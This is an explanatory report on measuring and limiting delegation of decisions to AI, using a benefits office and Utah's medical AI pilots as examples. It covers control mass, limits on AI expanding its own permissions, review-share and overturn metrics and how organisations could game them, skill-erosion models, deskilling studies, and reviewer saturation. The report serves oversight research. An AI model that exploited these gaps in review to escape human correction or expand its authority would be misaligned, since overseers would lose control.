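The second limit concerns delegation. O'Neill and colleagues want societies to favour "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, over agents that decide on people's behalf. They would also use AI for repetitive and dangerous work and keep teaching, care and the arts for people. Their analysis of 417 occupations suggests that companies may be using AI differently. On 2013 estimates, the jobs most open to automation tended to be the less satisfying ones, but on 2023 estimates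 that link had weakened or even reversed.

This limit is much harder to measure than a data centre's electricity use. The drafting system in the benefits office started as a tool and became a decision-maker when the caseworker stopped reading the drafts, although nobody had changed the software. A rule that sorted AI products into tools and agents would have missed this change.

A separate line of work, which can be confused with the Doughnut's ecological ceiling, treats AI as one more pressure on the Earth's own boundaries. Falk and Gaffney (2026), in *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI hyperscalers*, want companies to build and use AI in ways that support an economy within planetary boundaries. Another proposal would add a tenth planetary boundary based on the waste heat from AI's growth, minus any waste heat that AI saves by making the economy more efficient. Thomä and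 Caldecott expect digital services to add less than 0.1°C to global warming, though pollution and water use could be serious near individual sites. Such limits have the advantage of physical units, but they do not measure delegation. A country could run its data centres on clean power, stay within every environmental limit and still let AI make all its decisions.

### Limits on irreversible power

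Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, would limit what AI is authorised to do, regardless of how much people use it. They start from how cheap AI is to deploy. A new kind of power station takes years to build, but a company can copy a better model into thousands of workplaces almost at once. Organisations then send more decisions to whichever system is fastest and cheapest, and rare mistakes add up. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, the risk is 0.1% over a thousand actions and 63% over a million.

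To describe who is in charge, Shu and Wei define a quantity they call control mass:

control mass = rate of decisions × average impact × reach × φ

Reach is the number of places where a decision takes effect. The last factor, φ, is the share of decisions that can take effect without anyone outside the system having a real chance to reverse them. Whoever has the largest control mass is the effective centre of control.

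Suppose the AI system in the benefits office handles 3,000 claims a month, with impact and reach both set at 1. If staff properly review 90% of its decisions, φ is 0.1 and the control mass is 300. If they review only 10%, φ is 0.9 and the control mass is 2,700. Control mass therefore describes delegation better than computing power, which is the same in both cases because the system and its workload don't change.

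It is only partly measurable, though. An office can count decisions from its records and could estimate φ by watching its reviewers, but impact has no natural unit. Nobody can say how many wrongly refused housing claims equal one power cut, so any ranking of systems across a whole society would depend on weights that someone chose.

The three limits that Shu and Wei propose don't require that calculation. They call them sovereignty boundaries:

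1. AI has no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as the use of force or the shutdown of critical infrastructure.
2. AI has no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, energy systems, large computing clusters and capital accounts.
3. AI can't expand its own permissions, capabilities or number of copies faster than a small fixed rate unless someone outside approves.

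The second is the easiest to check, because an inspector can look up which accounts and passwords a system holds. The first needs a cutoff for "very costly", which Shu and Wei don't give, and it fails if the person who approves each decision does so without thinking. They expect competition between organisations to encourage such unthinking approval, because human review takes money and time.

Shu and Wei offer a theorem that people keep the largest control mass if all three limits hold, but the proof doesn't fully support it. The limits let AI make any number of reversible decisions, and enough of those could give it a larger total than any human institution. The proof avoids this problem by counting only the areas that the limits cover, where people stay in charge because the rules already require their approval. The third limit restricts the speed of expansion but not the total, so a system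 that gained one unit of capacity a month would gain 120 units in ten years. Outside reviewers could step in before then, but society would then be relying on their judgement rather than on the theorem.

Gradual disempowerment could occur without breaking any of the three rules. A claimant can appeal against a refused benefit, and an office can rehire a caseworker, so the rules would allow both the refusals and the staff cuts. After ten years of both, there may be nobody left who knows how to decide a claim. To catch this, the office would have to check regularly how hard it would be to return all decision-making to staff, as well as whether each decision could be reversed when the system made it.

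## What could be measured to track delegation

Delegation has five plausible control variables: the time it would take to return every decision to staff, the share of consequential decisions that a person reviews before they take effect, the time reviewers spend on each decision, the share of AI decisions that people overturn, and the number of independent suppliers an organisation relies on. The benefits office, for example, could measure the first and set a limit on it. A control variable has to be measurable, respond to what people do and be reliably linked to harm, and none of the five meets all three requirements by itself.

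Most of the data already exist, but the organisations that delegate usually hold them, and they may want the figures to look good.

| Measure | Who holds the data | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed beforehand | The organisation, in its case records | Review many trivial decisions and leave the serious ones unread |
| Review time per decision | The organisation or its software supplier, in system logs | Keep files open on screen without reading them |
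| Share overturned | The organisation; appeal bodies, for decisions that people contest | Pick reviewers who rarely disagree, or make appeals difficult |
| Time needed to run the service without AI | Nobody, until the organisation holds a drill | Hold the drill in a quiet week with borrowed staff |
| Number of independent suppliers | Purchasing departments | Buy the same model through several resellers |

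### Whether people review, and how well

The share of decisions that a person reviews beforehand is probably closest to what most people mean by human control, but it depends heavily on which decisions the office counts. If the office makes 800 approvals and 200 refusals a month, staff who read every approval and no refusals review 80% of decisions. Reading only the refusals would lower the share to 20%, although claimants would probably be much safer, so the office would need to count refusals separately.

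The reviewed share can also fall without anyone reviewing less. If the office starts using AI to recheck every claim each month, which staff never had time to do, the number of decisions rises and the share drops, even though people still decide everything they used to.

Review time helps show whether reviewers are actually examining the files. In an eight-hour day, a caseworker who signs 200 drafts has at most 2.4 minutes for each, while one who rereads 15 files has up to 32 minutes. Both would count as reviewing 100% of their files. More time doesn't always mean a better review, since confusing software can also slow a reviewer down. Variation between files may be more informative than the average, because someone who spends the same two minutes on a complicated refusal as on a routine renewal probably isn't studying either.

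The share of decisions that people overturn is the hardest measure to interpret, because a low figure can mean that the AI is good or that reviewers have stopped checking its work. Utah, which lets companies test medical AI under temporary agreements, uses the rate at which physicians agree with the AI to decide when a company may reduce human review. One company, Legion, has an AI system that handles prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review its first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the agreement rate must be above 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must be above 99%.

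That allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases. The company can therefore earn permission for less review more easily if its physicians miss some of the AI's mistakes. If the AI makes eight mistakes and the physicians notice all of them, they would agree with it 96.8% of the time, and the company would fail. If they notice only four, they would agree 98.4% of the time, and the company would pass.

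An organisation could reduce this problem by planting known mistakes among the real cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports already test X-ray operators this way, using software that adds images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. Recording how serious each disagreement is also helps, because a simple overturn rate would count a corrected typing error the same as a dangerous dose. In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, and assessors grade its disagreements with clinicians by the risk to the patient. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the reported incidents ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

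### Whether people could take the work back

The time needed to run a service without AI measures dependence, so it is the best of the five measures for detecting a loss that people couldn't easily reverse. It would identify an office that can turn off its AI but has no caseworkers to do the work, a problem that is easy to miss while the AI is running.

Suppose the office receives 3,000 claims a month. Deciding that many without AI would take ten caseworkers, but the office has only five left. If the AI stopped, the backlog would grow by 1,500 claims a month. If hiring and training five more people took six months, 9,000 claims would be waiting by the time the office could keep pace with new ones.

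Managers can use staffing records to estimate how well caseworkers could take over from an AI system that decides claims, but the estimate assumes that the caseworkers still know how to decide a claim, and skills can fade without use. A drill would test that assumption, though claimants might have to wait longer while staff practised. A good result wouldn't show that people currently have much influence over decisions, because an office could keep a capable reserve team and never let it decide anything.

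The number of suppliers measures a different kind of dependence. A simple count can mislead if one supplier handles most of the work, so economists often use an effective number, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If one supplier has 80% of the market and four others have 5% each, the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5. Even that is too high if several of them resell the same AI model, because one fault could stop them all.

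Having more suppliers doesn't reliably reduce danger either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that interactions between different organisations' AI agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Adding suppliers makes a service less vulnerable to one company's failure but can create more of these interactions. A country could also have fifty independent suppliers and still delegate every decision to AI. The number of suppliers can therefore supplement a measure of delegation but can't replace one.

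### One Utah pilot in three different zones

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 shows why the choice of measure matters. The start-up Nolla Health offers an app whose AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, using photographs of patients' faces and their answers to health questions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that physicians review the system's work in three stages.

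ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician review in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

Suppose a regulator wants people to review at least 50% of prescriptions and treats anything below 5% as high risk. Both thresholds are invented. Suppose also that the weekly sample covers 10% of prescriptions, about the share that Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives for a later stage of Utah's renewal pilot. For simplicity, each patient receives one prescription.

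| Measure | At 100 patients | At 500 patients | At 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients so far whose prescription a physician approved beforehand | 100%, safe | 20%, increasing risk | 2%, high risk |
| Share of new patients whose prescription a physician approves beforehand | 100%, safe | 0%, high risk | 0%, high risk |
| Share of new patients whose prescription a physician reviews before or after | 100%, safe | 100%, safe | 10%, increasing risk |

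At 500 patients, the same pilot is in the safe zone, the zone of increasing risk or the high-risk zone, depending on the measure.

The cumulative share is the least suitable measure for a warning because it describes the pilot's history better than its current practice. Physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance at the 101st patient, but the cumulative share stays at or above 50% through the 200th patient and at or above 5% through the 2,000th. The share for new patients drops to zero at once and stays there, so it can't show any later reduction in checking. The regulator would also need to track reviews after the fact to detect that.

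Reviewing prescriptions afterwards can't protect every patient. If a physician would disagree with 4% of prescriptions, that would be 176 among the 4,400 patients after the 600th, and a 10% sample would contain only about 18 of them. Reviewers could estimate the error rate quite well from the sample and decide to stop the pilot, but they would never see most of the mistakes. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected similarly to Utah's staged pilots, writing that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

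Utah may settle the definition of meaningful review in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation, published in November 2026, under which review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider has checked what the AI produced for that particular patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, the acne pilot would have no meaningful review from the 101st patient on, even while a physician was still checking every prescription within a day. The state's AI office has invited comments on the draft and may change it.

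People can keep some control even when the review share is zero. Nolla's system can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance, can't prescribe pills, and doesn't cover severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients who don't improve are passed to a clinician. Manheim and Homewood consider it a form of control when people set limits in advance and enforce them through software, and think such limits can work well for narrow tasks. An AI system that could prescribe any drug to anyone without review would have the same review share but be far more dangerous.

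The unit used to count checks also matters. Dinsmore reports that Doctronic's physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, while Legion's must check the first 250 requests in total. With 20 drug classes, Doctronic's rule would require 5,000 checks.

A pilot's plan doesn't show which stage the pilot has reached. In April 2026, physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal because the company had to show consistent safety before moving to the next stage, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Regulators therefore need current figures, which in Utah come largely from the companies. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and what happened to them. Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* explains that state audits rely on the reporting each agreement requires.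 The state can end an agreement at any time, which gives companies a reason to comply but also a reason to avoid reporting bad news.

### Work completed and work checked

Companies publish much more about what AI produces than about how people check it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

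These figures show that OpenAI's researchers could delegate much more in October than in March, but not what share of all the company's research went to agents, because the researchers chose which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% would understate the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to pick tasks that suited the agents.

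"Unaided" also describes how an agent finished a task, not whether a researcher checked the result before using it. Agents finished about 46 of 100 such tasks by themselves, and that figure would be the same whether OpenAI's staff had checked all 46 results or none. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, but that measures how much AI people use, so it has the same weakness as computing power.

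*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) comes closer to measuring review. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later undid didn't rise.

This is good evidence against an obvious collapse in quality, since serious faults in software tend to surface. It is weaker evidence that oversight kept up, because people revert a change only after noticing a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers used to make 100 changes, 4 of them faulty, and people noticed and reverted 2. Now they make 200 changes, 16 of them faulty, and people notice and revert 4. The share of changes reverted is still 2%, but the faulty changes left in the software have risen from 2 to 12.

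To rule this out, a firm could have experts thoroughly examine a random sample of accepted changes and count the faults that its normal review missed. This takes expert time, which the firm is short of after doubling its output.

### How much review is enough

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a formula for the amount of review that a system needs. It uses four quantities:

- *q* is the share of decisions that the AI gets right by itself.
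- *c* is the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch when they look.
- *r* is the share of decisions that they review.
- *p* is the share that has to be right in the end.

The AI's correct decisions and the corrected mistakes together have to reach the target:

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *c* × *r* ≥ *p*

Solving for the review share gives the capacity condition:

*r* ≥ (*p* − *q*) ÷ ((1 − *q*) × *c*)

In Azevedo's example, the AI gets 55% of decisions right, reviewers catch 65% of its mistakes, and the target is 80% correct. Reviewing every decision would raise accuracy by 29.25 percentage points. Reaching the target requires a gain of 25 points, so people have to review at least about 85% of decisions (0.25 ÷ 0.2925).

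The benefits office could use the same calculation. Suppose its AI gets 90% of 3,000 monthly claims right and the office wants 95%. If caseworkers catch 70% of the mistakes in the files they review, they have to review 0.05 ÷ 0.07, or 71%, of the files. That is about 2,140 files a month, which ten caseworkers can handle but five can't. If they catch only half of the mistakes, they have to review every file. If they catch 40%, they would have to review 125% of the files, which is impossible, so the office would need better reviewers or a better AI to reach its target.

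The formula gives a reason for choosing a particular limit, which the share of reviewed decisions alone does not. It also shows why *c* matters so much. Azevedo notes that organisations usually can't observe *c* directly and have to infer it from the errors that reviewers find. The formula also treats *c* as fixed, although reviewers tire and catch fewer mistakes as their workload grows, and it assumes that they never turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

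Azevedo describes another problem, masking, in which reviewers' corrections hide how weak the AI is. In a reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items, output at the review stage was 62% right before correction and 90% right afterwards. A manager who saw only the 90% might decide the AI no longer needed so much review. If review were then cut, accuracy would fall towards 62%. Organisations can avoid this mistake by recording the AI's results before and after people correct them.

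The evidence for *Minimal Oversight* is thin so far. Apart from the reconstructed workflow, Azevedo tested the formulas only in a simulator built on the same assumptions, and describes the validation as synthetic. In those simulations, a shortage of review capacity reduced quality by 0.106, about three times as much as deliberate interference. That fits the concern about overworked caseworkers, but real reviewers and AI systems could behave quite differently.

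The condition also concerns quality, regardless of whether a person or an AI system provides it. The reviewer can be another AI system, so an office could meet its 95% target with no people involved. A limit on delegation would have to count human review separately.

### Four limits at once

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes a set of limits that an AI system and the people around it have to meet together. Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, calls the conditions that satisfy all of them the admissible region. It is the nearest equivalent to a safe operating space at the level of a single service, and it consists of four inequalities:

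*D* ≤ τ₁, *A* ≥ τ₂, *C* ≤ τ₃, *E* ≥ τ₄

Each τ is a limit chosen by whoever governs the system. Basir gives illustrative values:

| Quantity | What it measures | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, fairness drift | How far the system's predictions for a group of people have moved from their starting point | At most 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no change |
| *A*, autonomy | 1 minus the share of decisions made by automation alone | At least 0.80 |
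| *C*, cognitive burden | Time spent switching tasks and working through explanations, plus a workload questionnaire | No higher than the baseline |
| *E*, explanation clarity | How well users understand the system's explanations | At least 4 out of 5 |

If the system leaves the region, the people running it take the smallest step that would bring it back, such as adding human review or restoring an earlier version of the software. The planetary boundaries framework does not include a response like this for when a boundary is crossed.

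The autonomy score is essentially the share of decisions with human involvement, but its definition doesn't settle what counts as involvement. Basir counts a decision as automation-only if it happens "without meaningful human review, override opportunity, or contestability". Suppose staff at the benefits office review 10% of its decisions and claimants can appeal against all of them. *A* is 1.0 if a right of appeal is enough to keep a decision out of the count, but 0.1 if a person must also have reviewed the decision, so the same office could be well inside the limit or far outside it.

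Fairness drift uses the system's own earlier behaviour as its reference state, so a system that treated one group badly from the first day could score zero as long as it never changed. The office would need a separate check on whether the starting point was fair. Basir proposes such checks at the design stage, including a limit on differences in error rates between groups.

Using four limits shows where they conflict. Suppose ten caseworkers review 3,000 of 5,000 monthly decisions, so *A* is 0.6. To reach 0.8, they would have to review 4,000, which means each would handle 20 files a day instead of 15 and have 24 minutes per file instead of 32. Their workload would probably rise above the baseline. The office could hire more people, or cut the total to 3,750 decisions a month and make claimants wait. With the same staff and the same number of decisions, it might be impossible to meet all four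 limits.

A single measure of delegation would hide that conflict. But Basir's limits are examples rather than findings, and nobody has yet shown that a service inside the region does less harm than one outside it. Basir leaves trials in real services to future work.

### Why delegation doesn't add up like carbon

CO2 from every country mixes into one atmosphere, so scientists can measure the total in one place and compare it with one limit. Delegation to AI couldn't be added up into a similar total, even with perfect figures on its use in every hospital and army.

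Suppose a country's hospitals issue a million prescriptions with the help of AI, and physicians review 90% of them. Its army uses AI to choose 100 targets, and nobody reviews them. The combined review share is 900,000 ÷ 1,000,100, which still rounds to 90%. The army's decisions barely affect the figure, although they may be the most important. Giving them more weight would raise the same difficulty as Shu and Wei's control mass, because somebody would have to choose the weights.

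Counting decisions is difficult even within medicine. For a single prescription, one AI system might recommend the drug, an insurer's system might approve the payment, and a pharmacy's system might release the package. If a physician reviews only the recommendation, the share of decisions reviewed by a person is either 100% or one third, depending on whether the prescription counts as one decision or three.

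When several systems work in sequence, the way they are connected can suggest how to combine their scores. Azevedo gives three rules. If every stage adds a chance of error, the scores are multiplied. If the result is only as good as the worst stage, the lowest score is used. If the stages contribute separately to the result, an average may be suitable. For stages that are right 95%, 95% and 50% of the time, the three rules give 45%, 50% and 80%. Hospitals and armies don't form a sequence like this, so their work doesn't show which rule to use.

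The records are also scattered. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that interact on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can count its own agents' decisions, but nobody has a complete log of the decisions agents make on the open internet.

A government could set separate limits for medicine, benefits, defence and other areas, and report the worst result in each instead of a single total. This resembles the local maps of damage to the living world more than the global limit on CO2. It would keep a good record in hospitals from hiding a bad one in the army, but would miss problems that appear only when several services fail together.

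Suppose ten benefits offices each pass a drill for working without AI by borrowing the same twenty experienced caseworkers. If all ten use the same supplier and its system fails, they will need two hundred caseworkers at once, but only twenty will be available.

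## Whether growing delegation has a threshold

Those ten offices would discover their shortage of caseworkers in a single day, even if they had been losing them slowly for a decade. The meaning of a limit on delegation depends on whether harm usually arrives this suddenly. If harm rises smoothly, as it does with drinking and driving, going slightly over the limit makes things only slightly worse, but if it jumps, people who go too far past the limit may not be able to get back.

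Ecologists still disagree about this for the living world, and they have far more field data than anyone has on delegation.

### How better AI could erode skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled a population that keeps its skills only by practising them. H is people's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they delegate. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H, and it stays fixed. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change:

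dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD̄]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do themselves, so learning slows as D rises. They also learn faster if they already know something. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets even a beginner make some progress. The last term represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate (D̄ is the population's average delegation). The remaining Greek letters set the speed of learning and forgetting and the strength of each motive to delegate.

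Together, the equations describe a loop in which people who delegate practise less and lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more.

Park and colleagues first solved the equations for a population of identical people. As long as K is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything. The fully skilled outcome becomes unstable only at K = 1, because until then a fully skilled person is better than the AI.

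Park and colleagues then simulated 100 separate people over 200 steps. Each person started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of tasks. Who delegated at each step was random, and skills also varied slightly at random. In 5% of steps the AI failed and everyone had to do the work themselves. They tried 50 values of K between 0.50 and 0.99 and ran the simulation 50 times for each.

| AI capability (K) | Average skill at the end (H) |
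|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill fell most steeply when the AI's capability, K, was near 0.85. At that point, a rise of 0.01 in K cut skill by about 0.12. When Park and colleagues varied the other settings, the steep drop remained, but its steepest point ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

They attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to chance. A run of bad luck can push some people below the level from which they would recover, and their delegation then encourages others. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin at 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them at the first step, whereas the result for K = 1 concerns fully skilled people. The figure of 0.85 therefore partly reflects how skilled people were when the AI arrived.

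### What the data can and can't support

Park and colleagues estimated the model's forgetting rate from four studies of skill loss, using one figure from each, but they didn't fit the part of the model that produces the threshold to data. In one study, doctors found about 21% fewer growths after 12 weeks, which gives a forgetting rate of −ln(0.79) ÷ 12, or about 0.02 a week. Any single decline yields some forgetting rate, so matching these figures doesn't test the model, as the paper acknowledges.

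A larger exercise fitted the model to 102 mathematics results from the international PISA school tests in 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close (R² = 0.946), but it used only the first equation, because the researchers took delegation from the internet figures instead of letting it respond to skill. With the rates fitted to the school tests, that equation alone gives a continuous decline without a jump: long-run skill would be about 0.7 if people delegated half of their tasks and about 0.3 if they delegated 70%. The model produces a sudden collapse only when skill and delegation affect each other, and nobody has fitted that feedback loop to data.

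The scale for K is also difficult to apply. Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional benchmarks by the scores of human experts. The result was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so on a literal reading the world had passed the 0.85 threshold by March 2023. The lack of a visible collapse doesn't refute the model, because the steps in the simulation have no fixed length in real time, but it does make 0.85 a poor candidate for a limit. Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

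Their results on practice may be more useful. At K = 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, and 40% raised it to 0.528. The paper correctly describes the 20% result as preserving 92% more capability, but people with that much practice still lost more than half of their initial skill.

### Why using less AI may not be enough

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, gets a threshold from a different assumption. Battu models people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which the paper calls adaptive capacity. People maintain it through exploration, such as diagnosing a fault themselves or testing several solutions. An AI that supplies finished answers gives them less reason to explore.

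If *s* is the amount of exploration, capacity changes like this (with *g* in place of Battu's symbol for the exponent):

dz/dt = ηsz^g(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term is rebuilding and the second is decay. In Battu's example η is 4, ρ is 1 and *g* is 2, and exploration falls with the intensity of AI use, *a*, as *s* = 0.85 − 0.6*a*. Capacity holds steady when rebuilding equals decay, which means:

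z(1 − z) = (1 − s) ÷ 4s

The left side is at most 0.25. The right side grows as people use more AI, and it reaches 0.25 when *a* is about 0.583. Above that intensity, decay exceeds rebuilding at every level of capacity, so z falls towards zero.

| Intensity of AI use | Where high capacity settles | Level below which capacity collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
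| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.583 | No high level remains | Always collapses |

The values in the last column cause hysteresis. Suppose a benefits office raises its AI use to 0.7, and by the time anyone notices, its capacity has fallen to 0.2. The managers return to 0.5, which used to be safe, but capacity keeps falling because an office at that intensity needs a capacity of at least 0.29 to recover. They would have to cut AI use below 0.40, although the collapse began only at 0.583. If capacity had dropped under 0.05, even giving up AI altogether wouldn't restore it, and the office would need to retrain its staff or hire experienced people.

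All of this depends on the exponent *g* being greater than 1, which means that rebuilding gets disproportionately harder as capacity shrinks. Battu argues that this happens because learning requires mentors, established routines and institutional memory, which disappear along with the skilled people. That is plausible for an office whose last experienced caseworker has just retired. But if *g* is exactly 1 and everything else stays the same, capacity declines smoothly as AI use rises, settling at 0.75 when use is 0.583 and at 0.25 when it is 1, and it recovers when people use less AI. Nobody has measured *g* for any real organisation, and Battu says the numbers are illustrations and "not calibrated estimates".

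An AI system could instead increase exploration by asking caseworkers for their own diagnosis first or giving them competing explanations to judge. In the model, more use of such a system would raise capacity. The office would therefore need to know how its staff use AI as well as how much.

A loss of adaptive capacity could also stay hidden for a long time, because staff who have lost most of it can still process familiar claims efficiently. The office might find out only when parliament rewrites the housing rules and nobody can work out how to apply them.

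Park and colleagues' model also shows hysteresis. Once people's skill has fallen to 0.1, even a poor AI with a capability of 0.3 is better than they are, so they keep delegating. Making the AI worse helps only if people stop using it. Park and colleagues write that a society that had delegated for a decade would then need centuries of practice to recover, but their equation doesn't support this. With their learning rate of 0.05 and no AI, skill climbs from 0 to 0.5 in about 92 steps, less than half the length of the simulation. The paper's estimate of about 2,000 steps doesn't account for how much learning speeds up as skill returns. In this model, getting people to give up an AI that is better than they are is harder than rebuilding their skill.

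### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. From late 2021, the centres used an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

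Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true change could be quite small or much larger. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they couldn't adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, because they had no record of it. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest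 at the start, as would happen if those high rates had been partly due to chance.

The doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI switched on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A severe loss of skill could explain the drop, but so could a change in the patients.

A Norwegian trial tested more directly whether such a loss lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients found to have a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, then fell to 36.3% without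 it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors showed neither a lasting gain nor a lasting loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover once it is gone. If so, this is a real drawback of delegation but not hysteresis. The Norwegian result is also limited, because the AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results even while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. In addition, some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

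Other studies found no loss or even a gain. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors, in which those who were good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI and the weaker ones didn't change significantly. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later examinations, though it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, identified only one study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill after using AI, the Polish one.

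### People who never learn the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with access did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in a later exam without AI than students without it. A GPT-4 tutor designed to guide students' own work largely avoided this harm.

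Adults show a similar effect over a much shorter time. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On three further problems, the same for everyone, people who had been using it did worse and were less persistent.

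In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. This fits the assumption in both models that skill comes from practice, although people who choose to work independently may differ in other ways.

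*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill. They may still matter for a benefits office. If new caseworkers learn the job by approving drafts, the office could lose its expertise as older staff retire, even if no individual forgets anything.

### When agents work faster than people can check

Oversight could also fail if reviewers keep all their skill but have too much to review, which Reid and colleagues describe as saturation. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), if reviewers' capacity grows slowly and others can easily produce more material, review becomes nominal once the volume stays above that capacity.

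Suppose a benefits office has ten caseworkers who can together reread 3,000 of its AI's refusals a month. They can keep up indefinitely if the AI issues 2,900, but at 3,100 the backlog grows by 100 every month. The threshold comes from the caseworkers' capacity, so the office can calculate where it is before reaching it.

Above 3,000 refusals, the harm depends on how the staff respond. If they read 3,000 files properly and let the rest through, then 3,100 refusals leave only 100 unread, and the harm grows gradually from there. It is worse if they skim every file. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of refusals are mistaken, and that caseworkers catch 70% of the mistakes when they read 3,000 files but only 30% when they read 6,000. Going from 3,000 files to 6,000 would then reduce the mistakes they catch from 210 to 180 and raise the mistakes they miss from 90 to 420. In the simulations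 in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more decisions to a tiring reviewer can likewise make the outcome less safe.

AI agents make saturation more likely because they give reviewers so much to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details of what agents do as dense, long, quickly generated and spread across software components that can change or disappear before anyone looks. Many organisations still supervise their agents closely. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed systems found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. This gives people many chances to check the agents, but it also means that reviewers' work grows with the agents' output.

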